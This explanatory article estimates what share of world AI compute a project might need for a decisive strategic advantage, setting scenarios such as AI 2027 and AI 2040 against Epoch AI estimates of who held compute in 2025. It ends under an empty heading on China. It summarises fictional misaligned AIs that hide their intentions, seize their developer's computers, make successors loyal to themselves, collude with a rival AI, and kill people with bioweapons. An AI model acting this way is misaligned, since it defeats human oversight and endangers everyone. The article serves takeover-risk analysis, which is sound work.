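# How much of the world's AI compute a project would need for a decisive strategic advantage

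## What do "decisive strategic advantage" and "share of world compute" mean?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The holder could be a government, a company, or an artificial intelligence (AI) system that has escaped its developers' control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which he asked whether one AI project might get so far ahead of the others that it could dictate the future. Much of the later discussion links that possibility to compute, the processing capacity of the chips used to train and run AI models. In several AI takeover scenarios, the leading project has a specified fraction of the world's compute. Writers disagree about what counts as a decisive strategic advantage, and two correct figures for the same company's share of compute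 can differ threefold because that term has no single definition either.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient for "complete world domination". A project with that advantage could form what he calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, but he distinguished having the advantage from using it. His example is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons. It may have been able to turn that monopoly into permanent control by threatening, or bombing, any country that started a nuclear weapons program. Doing so would have caused appalling human and political damage, and the United States did not attempt it.

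*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by the blogger pimpale, puts willingness back into the definition. An actor has the advantage, in this version, if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. This definition is easier to check against a concrete plan. It also makes the advantage depend on the holder's character. A germ that would kill almost everyone might be useful to a terrorist group but not to a democracy.

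A market lead falls well short of either standard, because competitors can copy a successful firm's products and the state it operates in can tax it, break it up or take it over. A military edge usually falls short too. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner grants that a country can fall behind in one or two military technologies and make up for it elsewhere. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans, would be different because it could compress decades of weapons research into a short time. Even a large edge may not be enough against a nuclear power. Deterrence depends on the victim's ability to strike back after a first strike, so pimpale points out that a decisive advantage has to remove the enemy's ability or will to retaliate, or make the retaliation harmless.

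Temporary leads are harder to distinguish from decisive advantages, since every decisive advantage begins as a temporary lead. A lead is decisive if the holder can use it, while it lasts, to keep rivals from ever catching up. How many months that takes depends on how fast AI is improving at the time. The American nuclear monopoly was only a temporary lead, since it ended after four years.

An AI could also do immense harm with far less power than Bostrom's definition requires. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, calls this a "major strategic advantage", which requires only enough power to pose a catastrophic risk to society. An AI that moved too early might kill hundreds of millions of people and still be defeated. A share of compute too small for domination could therefore still be dangerous.

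### AI compute and its unit

These chips are mostly Nvidia's graphics processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Their speeds differ a good deal, so a plain count would mislead. The usual unit is therefore the H100-equivalent (H100e), which measures each chip against Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. The research group Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e.

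The unit measures a chip's peak arithmetic speed, which real work never reaches. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that the main phase of training achieves 15% to 35% of that peak, and that reinforcement learning (in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens what worked) achieves a lower percentage.

Memory is a more serious omission. A chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory to produce each word of an answer, and memory speed often limits output more than arithmetic does. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American export rules for China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that the H200 has over six times the H20's processing power. The H200 has the same processor die as the H100, so an H20 counts as less than a sixth of an H100e. Yet ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*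 reports that the H20 generates up to 20% more text per second than an H100 because its memory is larger and faster.

The gap also appears in world totals. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit processing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A project with a modest share in H100e could hold a much larger share of the hardware best suited to running AI workers, or a smaller one. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the takeover scenario *AI 2027*, switches units to account for this. The chips its imagined company uses to run its AI researchers in late 2027 amount to 1 million H100s by processing speed and 2 million by memory bandwidth.

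Training and experiments are two of the three main ways developers use compute. Training compute is used to produce a model, including the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas before a developer risks a full training run on them. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. Much of the rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and other research.

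Inference compute runs finished models. A chatbot uses it to answer customers, but a developer can also run copies of its model in-house to write code and plan experiments for the next model. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between inference and all research uses. A company's total compute is therefore a poor guide to how much research it is doing, though it indicates how much the company could do if it stopped serving customers.

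### What a share is a share of

A developer's share of compute depends on whether we count the chips it owns or the chips it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own almost none of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's ownership figures assign rented chips to the cloud companies, so they show almost no compute for either developer. Some chips are hard to assign even by use. Cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from servers that the developers may not control and so could not divert to research. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), including or excluding those servers changes a developer's total by around 10% to 25%.

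An AI lab inside a large technology company gets only part of the company's chips. Google, for example, rents some of its chips to outsiders, including direct competitors of its own lab, Google DeepMind, and uses others for search and advertising.

A project's share of world compute also depends on whether the total counts chips sold or chips running. Chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and weeks or months pass before the chips are running in a data center. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

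A company's share of world compute also depends on whether it is measured against the existing stock or the new supply. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled during 2025, so about two thirds of what existed in December had arrived that year. A company that started such a year with 10% of the stock and bought 25% of the new supply would end it with 20% of the stock. If the stock grew from 100 units to 300, the company would have its original 10 plus 50 of the 200 new ones. When the stock grows this fast, a company's share of it moves quickly toward its share of purchases, and last year's figure is soon out of date.

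A hypothetical company, Harrow, shows how these choices combine. Chip makers have sold 12 million H100e worldwide, of which 8 million are running. Harrow owns 3 million and runs 2 million of them. Of those 2 million, it rents 500,000 to outside customers, uses 540,000 to rank advertisements and videos, and leaves 960,000 for its AI lab.

| Definition of the share | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harrow's whole fleet, out of all chips sold | 3 million ÷ 12 million | 25% |
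| The lab's running chips, out of all running chips | 0.96 million ÷ 8 million | 12% |
| The lab's running chips, out of all chips sold | 0.96 million ÷ 12 million | 8% |

The 8% figure compares chips in use with a total that includes chips not yet installed. This is an easy mistake to make because analysts have better data on chip sales than on which chips are running. The 12% figure is the most useful of the three for a takeover scenario, where the most relevant meaning of "compute share" is the fraction of the world's operating AI compute that an actor can use. The 25% figure still matters because Harrow's directors could free up more compute by ending the rentals and cutting the advertising business's supply. Google is the closest real example. By Epoch AI's median estimates, at the end of 2025 it owned about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), had 3.4 million running, and let DeepMind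 use about 1.6 million.

### From compute to power over rivals

The argument that compute leads to domination has three steps. A larger share of compute lets a project do AI research faster, especially once AI systems do most of that research. Faster research gives the project more capable AI than its rivals have. That lead then gives it weapons, cyberattacks or industrial output that rivals cannot withstand. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a 2026 conference paper, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues call this belief the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect the lead to keep growing, because better AI systems are also better AI researchers.

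Without such a mechanism, there would be little reason to worry about a project's share of compute. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this point with some arithmetic in the discussion under Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter. He started from a team with a billion-dollar budget. A thousandfold gain in productivity would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries, and a ten-thousandfold gain would give it only a modest fraction of world output. He thought an abrupt change in what counts as a resource was a more realistic route. If AI research capacity suddenly went from a small part of the world's wealth to most of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. Christiano thought this unlikely, particularly if people saw it coming. Hundreds of billions of dollars a year now go into AI chips and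 data centers, so many investors evidently see something coming, and the surprise he described has become harder to imagine.

A project with more compute may not progress faster. The companies with the most chips do not necessarily have the best models, and a project can use its chips on serving customers or on bad ideas. A follower also needs less compute than a leader. Denain and Wu observe that if most research spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost.

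Speed may also fail to produce a lasting lead. Researchers change jobs and spies steal secrets. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the best downloadable models had been only about four months behind the best closed ones. Bostrom accepted that imitation favors the follower, but only up to a point, since a project that falls far enough behind may no longer understand what it is trying to copy. He also expected progress to accelerate, in which case a gap that stays the same in months keeps widening in capability. If progress is slower and steadier, several projects go through the transition together, and pimpale, who expects something like this from today's language models, considers a decisive advantage less likely as a result.

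The last step has the least evidence behind it. Even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, physical tests and soldiers who can use it, and a country under attack might still launch a few nuclear missiles. Rivals who believe in the whole sequence also have a motive to strike before it finishes. Under what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine, this step doesn't happen at all, because AI takes over a great deal of human work without giving any state the means to overpower the rest. Since all three steps have to hold, moderate doubts about each of them compound. Someone who gave each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones had held, would give the whole sequence about a 34% chance.

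Humans need not stay in charge of the winning project. In a misaligned takeover, an AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended takes control. It starts with whatever compute its project controls, so it doesn't need to buy or steal chips at first, and the research it does for the project makes it stronger. People who expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence largely agree with the dominance doctrine about how fast AI will advance, but disagree about whether anyone will be able to control it.

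An AI may get only part of its developer's compute. Dean's forecast for the end of 2027 has the leading company using 6% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for research experiments, and the AI could use the 35% only while its managers kept approving its work. An AI in Harrow's lab would start with at most the lab's 12%. To get the rest of the company's running chips, it would have to persuade the directors to hand them over, or break in.

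## What compute shares do the takeover scenarios assume?

The figure of about a fifth comes mainly from one scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute in August 2027, shortly before its newest AI begins working against the company. China has 10%. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, produced the scenario, and most of the scenario's compute figures come from a supplement by Romeo Dean.

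Other scenarios are less specific. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), which forecasts a race to superintelligence rather than a takeover, gives the size, cost and power demand of the largest data centers but no one's share of the world's AI compute. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, a 2025 story by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, gives no share either. The AI Futures Project's second scenario, AI 2040's *Plan A* (2026), describes how governments could prevent a takeover, and the relevant share there is that of a secret project that violates a treaty.

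| Scenario | Date | Leading project's share | China's share | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, Dean's supplement | End of 2024 | 5% | 14% | Stated |
| *AI 2027*, story | Mid-2026 | About 16–20% | 12% | Leader inferred from full-year power and cost figures; China stated |
| *AI 2027*, story | August 2027 | 20% | 10% | Stated |
| *AI 2027*, Dean's supplement | End of 2027 | 15–20% | 12–13% | Stated |
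| *Situational Awareness* | 2028 | Largest cluster equals about 10% of one year's chips | No figure | Inferred |
| Clymer's story | About 2027 | No figure | No figure | Neither |
| *AI 2040*, secret project | After a deal in 2029 | Under 1% | No figure | Inferred |

### OpenBrain's path to a fifth

OpenBrain represents whichever American company is leading, and its competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain focuses on AI that speeds up AI research. By March 2027 its AI does all the coding, and by September a model called Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. Dean gives the company's share of world compute during the training of each successive model. Multiplying that share by the world's stock of compute gives the amount the company has.

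| Training period | World stock (H100e) | OpenBrain's share | OpenBrain's compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 – May 2025 | 10 million | 6% | 0.6 million |
| July 2025 – February 2026 | 18 million | 9% | 1.6 million |
| April 2026 – March 2027 | 38 million | 14% | 5.3 million |
| March – August 2027 | 60 million | 16% | 9.6 million |
| August – December 2027 | 80 million | 18% | 14.4 million |

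OpenBrain's share triples over this period while its compute grows 24-fold. Most of the growth therefore comes from the expansion of the whole industry, which also increases its rivals' compute.

### How Dean forecasts the world's stock

Dean bases his estimate on chip supply. He counts any chip at least about a quarter as efficient as an H100, and estimates that the world had 8.5 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2024. He assumes that each year chips become 1.35 times as powerful for a given area of silicon and factories produce 1.65 times as much area. Together, these multiply the total by about 2.2 a year, which he gives as 2.25. At that rate, the world would have nearly 100 million H100e by the end of 2027.

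The first rate continues a trend that Epoch AI had measured, and Dean checks it against Nvidia's plans. He expects the Rubin chip to be in wide use by 2027 and to perform six times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, with about 2.4 times the silicon area. Performance per unit of area would therefore grow 2.5 times over three years, or about 1.35 times a year.

Dean bases the second rate, growth in chip area, on the two scarcest parts of the supply chain: advanced packaging, which connects a processor to its memory, and high-bandwidth memory. Silicon wafers are less scarce. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, devoted at most 3% of its two relevant production lines to AI chips in 2023. Dean expects suppliers to double their raw packaging and memory capacity each year. He divides by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make and more of them come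 out faulty, which gives growth of roughly 1.65 times a year. He expects growth to fall to about 1.25 times a year after 2027, when AI would have used up TSMC's spare wafer capacity.

This part of the forecast has held up fairly well. Dean expected 18 million H100e by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's later count of chips sold was about 20 million. Dean's growth rate of 2.25 times a year looks less reliable, because Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022.

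The faster the world's compute grows, the harder it is for any company to gain share. Dean assumes the leading company's compute grows 3.4 times a year. If the world's stock grew 3.3 times a year, that company's share would rise from 5% to only about 5.5% in three years. To reach 20%, its compute would have to keep growing faster than the world's, however fast that is.

### How the leading company gets its share

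Dean first estimates who will own the chips, then who will use them. For ownership in 2025, he relies on announced budgets. For example, Microsoft had said it would spend $80 billion on AI. Dean assumes that 70% of this goes on servers and that each H100e costs $23,000, so Microsoft gains 2.4 million H100e. His 2027 figures depend more on judgment. Microsoft, Google and Amazon each own 18% of the world's compute, and Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI own 9% each. The leading AI company, which had been renting nearly all its compute, spends about $90 billion on its own data centers and gets 6%.

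The share of compute a company uses can differ from the share it owns. Dean estimates that OpenAI was renting about 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024, or 5% of the world's total. Google owned 21%, but he thinks it used only around 30% of that to develop AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do), so its AGI effort had about 6% of the total. OpenAI, which Dean uses as an illustrative future leader, therefore started with slightly less compute than Google's AGI effort, one of the rivals it was supposed to beat.

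By the end of 2027 he gives OpenAI 20% of world compute, Google's AGI effort 16% and xAI 12%. Some of this comes from new construction, since Microsoft builds aggressively for OpenAI, and some from switching existing chips to AGI work, as Google raises the portion it devotes to AGI from 30% to 90%. The rest comes from smaller users, whom the AI companies outbid. The share held by other American users falls from 23% to 11%, and the share held by users outside the United States and China falls from 18% to 11%.

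A company's share at the end of 2027 depends mostly on how much compute it acquires that year, because in Dean's forecast chip makers produce 60 million of the world's 100 million H100e then. A company with 14% of the 40 million that existed at the start of the year would have 5.6 million. To finish with 20 million, or 20%, it would need another 14.4 million, about a quarter of the year's output. A company that couldn't finance purchases on that scale would fall well short of 20%, even if it had led for years.

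Dean summarizes the leader's gain in share as 1.5 times a year, but elsewhere he puts it at 1.4 times a year, and he also attributes a fourfold increase by December 2027 to gains in share. Starting from 5%, three years of growth at 1.4 times a year gives about 14%, three years at 1.5 gives 17%, and a fourfold increase gives 20%. His headline range of 15–20% covers most of this spread. He also has xAI using only the chips it owns, yet it owns 9% of the world's compute and uses 12%. Differences of two or three percentage points in these forecasts are too small to rely on.

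Another reason the starting figure is probably a little low is that Dean divides the chips OpenAI was using by all the chips produced, whether or not they were running. If installation took three months, about 1.25 million of the 5 million H100e made in 2024 would not yet have been running at the end of the year, and OpenAI's share of the running chips would have been a little over 6%.

The gain in share can't continue for long either. A company that had 20% at the end of 2027 and kept multiplying its share by 1.5 each year would pass 100% in 2031. Dean makes a related point in comments on the forum LessWrong, where he writes as romeo. He breaks the growth of training compute into better chips, more chips, and a rising fraction of the world's chips used for a single training run. The last is a one-time gain. Once it ends, and once AI has absorbed TSMC's spare capacity, he expects growth to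 slow from about 3.4 times a year to about 1.56 times.

In this forecast, a high compute share is partly a result of being ahead in AI, as well as a cause of it. Dean models a single leading company because he expects its lead to compound. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, while automated research helps the company improve its models further. He forecasts that the leader's revenue will be $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027. He calls the choice of a single leader very uncertain and says the label could apply to any of the top three companies. His summary gives each of the largest two or three companies 15–20% of compute.

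A competitor with 16% of the world's compute has four fifths as much as a leader with 20%. Yet in *AI 2027*, the systems that OpenBrain's American rivals release in July 2027 only approach what OpenBrain had in January. Compute alone would hardly produce a six-month gap. OpenBrain is ahead because it automated its research earlier and kept its best models to itself.

### Where the story and the supplement differ

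In the story, OpenBrain has 20% of world compute in August 2027. American companies, including OpenBrain, have 70% in total and China has 10%. That leaves 50% for the other American companies and 20% for other countries. The White House considers giving OpenBrain some of the other companies' data centers, which would raise its share to 50%, but this is only a contingency plan at this stage.

OpenBrain reaches 20% earlier in the story than in the supplement, where it has 16% until August and 18% for the rest of the year. The story's figures for 2026 also suggest a larger share than the 14% in Dean's table. OpenBrain uses 6 of the 38 gigawatts that AI uses worldwide, or 16%, and the chips it uses would cost $200 billion to own, out of $1 trillion worldwide, or 20%. Power and cost are imperfect measures of processing speed, since newer chips do more work per watt and per dollar.

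The story puts the American total at 70%, which is lower than in Dean's projection for the end of 2027. That projection gives users in China 13% and users in other countries 11%, which leaves about 76% for users in the United States. American companies own a larger share, 87%, with Chinese companies owning 8% and firms in other countries 5%. The 70% is best read as a rounded figure for use.

### China at 10%, 12% or 13%

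China's share varies between passages because Dean sometimes counts all Chinese compute and sometimes only the part devoted to AGI. He puts total Chinese use at 13% in 2027 and assumes that 90% of it goes to AGI development, which gives 12%. For the end of 2024 he estimates a total of 14%, but he puts the portion devoted to AGI at 20% in one passage and 40% in another. Either way, China's total share stays roughly flat while its government moves the chips into a single national effort.

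In the story, China has 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, from a mixture of smuggled chips, older chips bought legally, and domestic chips about three years behind the best made in Taiwan. Its share falls to 10% by August 2027. The United States tightens its export rules that month, which is too late to explain the drop.

Dean's own method gives a result close to the lower number. For 2024, he added the 9% owned by China's four largest technology companies to half of the 9% owned in the rest of the world, because much of the second 9% was in Malaysia and Singapore and probably served Chinese users. The sum is 13.5%, near his 14%. The same calculation with his 2027 ownership figures gives 8% plus half of 5%, or 10.5%. His published 13% for 2027 therefore seems to require either more smuggling or a bigger Chinese share of data centers in other countries.

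*Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a forum post, objected that Dean's forecast of chip production almost ignored Chinese manufacturers. It pointed to Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links hundreds of chips closely enough to run large models quickly, and argued that the system could in principle rival Nvidia's hardware if cost were no object. The criticism is fair of the production section, which Dean builds around TSMC and the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix. He includes Chinese factories only when he divides the chips among countries.

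romeo's reply is largely about cost. He estimates that the Huawei system provides about half as much compute per dollar as American companies can get, and that those companies are investing four to five times as much as Chinese companies. Together, these figures imply that American companies add eight to ten times as much compute, so China would get about 9–11% of what the two countries buy. That fits the story's 10% better than the supplement's 13%. Smuggled chips and rented foreign data centers would raise China's share.

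*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an independent estimate from the same month as the scenario, is slightly higher. It found that the United States had about 75% of the total performance in its dataset and China 15%. The dataset covers large AI computing systems but not chips in smaller installations, so it supports the general proportion but is too incomplete to show whether China has 10% or 13%.

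The choice of figures affects how outmatched China is in the scenario. OpenBrain has twice the compute of all China if the shares are 20% and 10%, but one and a half times as much if they are 18% and 12%. In August 2027, DeepCent, the company at the center of China's effort, is progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, which *AI 2027* attributes mainly to a shortage of compute. If China's share were 13%, that gap would be harder to explain without some further disadvantage, such as inferior algorithms.

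Dean doesn't expect the American advantage to last, and thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in both compute and AI capability after 2030. By then China might have learned to make its own extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips, while American developers might be struggling to get enough electricity. The plot of *AI 2027* would therefore need different compute shares if it were set in 2033.

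### Scenarios with cluster sizes or no figures at all

*Situational Awareness* projects the size of the largest training cluster, a set of connected chips that can work on one model. Aschenbrenner expected it to reach about 1 million H100e in 2026, 10 million in 2028 and 100 million by 2030. The 2030 cluster would cost over a trillion dollars and need around 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of American electricity production when he wrote.

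These figures give only a rough share. Aschenbrenner also projected worldwide shipments of about 100 million H100e for 2028, so a cluster of 10 million H100e would equal a tenth of that year's shipments. The owner's actual share of the world's AI compute could be much lower, because the world would also have chips from earlier years, or much higher, because a company that could build such a cluster would have other data centers too.

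Aschenbrenner's 2030 cluster of 100 million H100e would alone match the entire world stock that Dean expected at the end of 2027, which shows how far apart their forecasts are. But Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't require the cluster to be any particular share of the world's compute. He measures an advantage in years, and suggested that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's military superiority over Iraq in 1991. He worried that China could close the gap by stealing algorithms and building power plants faster, and he expected the American government to take charge of the leading effort before the end of the decade. His essays explain why a country would want more compute than its rival, but not how much more it would need.

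In Clymer's story, a company called OpenEye builds an AI called U3, which hides its intentions and secretly takes control of OpenEye's computers. U3 then helps provoke a war between the United States and China and releases biological weapons. The humans who might have stopped it are dead or scattered before it has a large industrial base of its own. OpenEye must have enough compute to automate its research before anyone else does, but Clymer doesn't say what fraction of the world's supply that is.

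This omission matters little to the plot, because U3 wins by deceiving and killing people, and neither depends directly on outnumbering the world's other AI systems. It would matter more if another company had an AI of similar ability that was loyal to its owners and on guard against U3. The side with more compute could then run more copies, so Clymer would have to say which side that was.

### A secret project in *AI 2040*

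*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen et al., 2026), the AI Futures Project's second scenario, was published in July 2026. It describes a world where the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the agreement, it would have arrived in 2030. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a prediction of what governments will do, so its distribution of compute can't be read as a forecast the way OpenBrain's 20% can.

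Under the agreement, all AI research is public and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The danger is that a government or company hides some chips and builds superintelligence in secret, so auditors inspect the data centers and track new chips from the factory. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States can be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips are in places where it can check how they are used. China has similar knowledge of American chips.

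That leaves at most 1.5% of China's chips for secret work. Converting this to a share of world compute requires an estimate of China's total share. A draft compute forecast for *Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's place in AI, projected that about 70% of the world's AI compute would be in the United States by the end of the decade and 15% in China. The forecast draws partly on the AI Futures Project's work, but the regional split is its own. With China at 15%, its hidden chips would be at most about 0.2% of world compute.

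A contributor to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, an online discussion in which the scenario's authors took part, says that even a skillful project that began diverting chips before the agreement would have about 30 times less compute than the leading labs had before it. If a leading lab had 15% to 20% of the world's compute at that time, the project would have the equivalent of about 0.5% to 0.7% of that total. The project would also have trouble staying hidden, and inspectors watching the legal AI systems would make it hard to use those systems for its research.

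These numbers are the closest the AI Futures Project's scenarios come to a share that is too small for a decisive strategic advantage. The secret project fails to get far partly because it has less than 1% of the chips, but also because it has to hide and can't easily use the best AI systems as researchers. Without inspectors, the same 0.7% would be more dangerous, particularly since the project could read everyone else's published algorithms.

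AI 2040, by the same authors, says less about what share would win an unrestricted race. It doesn't expect the winner to have much of a lead, but it says the winner's leaders might control the world's only superintelligent AI systems for some months, and that some of their options would amount to taking over the world. Like Aschenbrenner's claim, this one is about time rather than compute share, though the period is much shorter. A company could have such a lead with 10% of the world's compute if its rivals had 8% each and were a few months behind.

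In 2025, the AI Futures Project projected that AI computing would use 435 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. The compute forecast for *Europe 2031* assumes slower growth because of supply chain limits, and reports that the AI Futures Project's newer work does too. Slower growth in the world's stock of AI compute would also slow changes in who has it.

### Is 20% supposed to be enough?

None of these works bases its share on an estimate of what a takeover would require. In *AI 2027*, Dean extrapolates the leader's 20% share from budgets, chip prices and expected revenue. He describes his sections on production and distribution as relatively independent of the story, and the same reasoning would support 20% in a forecast where AI remained obedient.

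The way the team wrote the story points to the same conclusion. They began with the period up to mid-2025, then wrote each following period in turn until they reached an ending, without aiming for a particular outcome. Because they didn't start with a takeover and ask how much compute it needed, the 20% is just the share OpenBrain happens to have when the trouble starts, and isn't evidence of what they considered sufficient.

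The figure has some indirect support. The authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and took comments from over 100 people. If a company with a fifth of the world's compute had seemed far too weak for its role, someone would probably have objected. But players usually take the starting resources as given. Few would have compared a 20% company with a 10% one while holding everything else fixed, which is the comparison needed to establish a threshold.

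Compute does affect the plot, mainly by slowing OpenBrain's rivals. DeepCent's shortage keeps it from catching up even after it steals one of OpenBrain's models. OpenBrain is short of compute too. In September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, yet its algorithms improve only about 50 times faster than they would without AI, because the copies have to wait for experiments. A larger share of the world's compute would have sped up its progress. The American government's plan to raise OpenBrain's share to 50% also suggests that officials in the story don't think a fifth is safe if China begins to catch up.

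The takeover depends much more on trust. Agent-4 doesn't try to escape from its data center because it expects OpenBrain to keep giving it more responsibility. OpenBrain has it run the company's cybersecurity and design its successor, which Agent-4 plans to make loyal to itself. In the darker of the story's two endings, the American AI strikes a bargain with China's AI at humanity's expense, rather than overpowering it with superior numbers. Neither system is loyal to its makers. An AI that can ally with its strongest rival needs a smaller share of compute than one that has to defeat it.

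If the leading company has 12% of the world's compute, Dean's forecast of concentration will have been wrong, but the kind of takeover he and his colleagues describe could still happen. Reaching 20% wouldn't by itself give a company a decisive advantage. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in 2025 at 20–30%, so two or three leading developers together were needed to match OpenBrain's share.

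## How do the assumed shares compare with who holds compute in 2026?

No AI developer appears to have had a fifth of the world's compute at the end of 2025, the date of the latest detailed estimates. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e, or 10–15% of the compute then operating. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20%. Those two, xAI, and the AI labs inside Google and Meta probably had less than half in total. Much of the rest probably ran smaller companies' models, freely downloadable models, and systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

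### Who uses the compute

In September 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate for each of the five developers, with a range it considers 90% likely to contain the true figure. xAI appears in the list as SpaceXAI, the name it took after SpaceX bought it.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% range | Share of operating compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11–15% |
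| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10–11% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6–7% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4–5% |

The lower share in each row assumes that new chips take three months to install, which leaves 16 million H100e running worldwide. The higher share assumes six months, which leaves 12 million. The longer delay also reduces how many of Google's and Meta's own chips are running, so their labs' shares change less than the other developers' do. Together, the five developers have 38% if installation takes three months and 47% if it takes six.

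OpenAI's range lies entirely inside DeepMind's, so either could have been the largest user. Neither is likely to have reached 20% of the world's AI compute. The top of OpenAI's range is 18% of the smaller world total, and DeepMind would have needed about 90% of Google's running chips to reach 20%.

### How power and spending become H100e

OpenAI says the data centers it uses had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this into H100e by calculating how many chips that much power could run. An H100, with its share of the server and other equipment, draws about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100e.

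The mix of chips therefore makes a large difference. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would be 1.3 million H100e if it used only H100s, and 2.3 million if it used only GB200s. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia had recently been selling, which gives 1.74 million. OpenAI's power figures probably cover only the computing equipment, but if they include cooling and the rest of the building, the total falls to just over 1 million.

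Spending provides a second estimate. At the end of 2024, Anthropic was spending about $3.6 billion a year on compute. Renting one H100e at $1.95 an hour costs about $17,100 a year, so Anthropic's spending would have paid for about 209,000 of them. The same method gives OpenAI 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, close to the estimate from power. The two estimates differ more for the end of 2024, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

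The 2025 figure for Anthropic relies on a less trustworthy source, a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on compute that year. This may be because much of its capacity arrived late in the year and the Amazon chips it uses are cheaper. A single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100e, so the total of 1.19 million is plausible.

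It is hard to estimate how much of their parent companies' compute DeepMind and Meta's lab use. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which averages to 46%. The true figure could be anywhere from a third to two thirds. Meta's lab gets about half of Meta's running chips in the central estimate, but that range is also wide. Both labs could therefore move up or down the table even if no company's total number of chips changed.

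### Who owns the compute

Ownership is much more concentrated than use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned about 25% of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. Its own TPUs made up almost 4 million of its 5 million H100 equivalents. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned about 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. The other owners include smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, projects backed by governments outside the United States, and Chinese companies.

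These estimates start from total chip sales. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among them using financial analysts' estimates, which it checks against each company's capital spending. The total can also be wrong. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) corrected a total that was about 1 million H100e, or 5%, too high because it counted some of Oracle's chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other".

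Google already owns more than the fifth of the world's AI compute assumed for OpenBrain. Its lab uses less than half of what Google owns, but if Google kept its chips for itself, it would also take compute from a competitor, because Anthropic is one of its cloud customers.

### China's 5%, 9% and 14%

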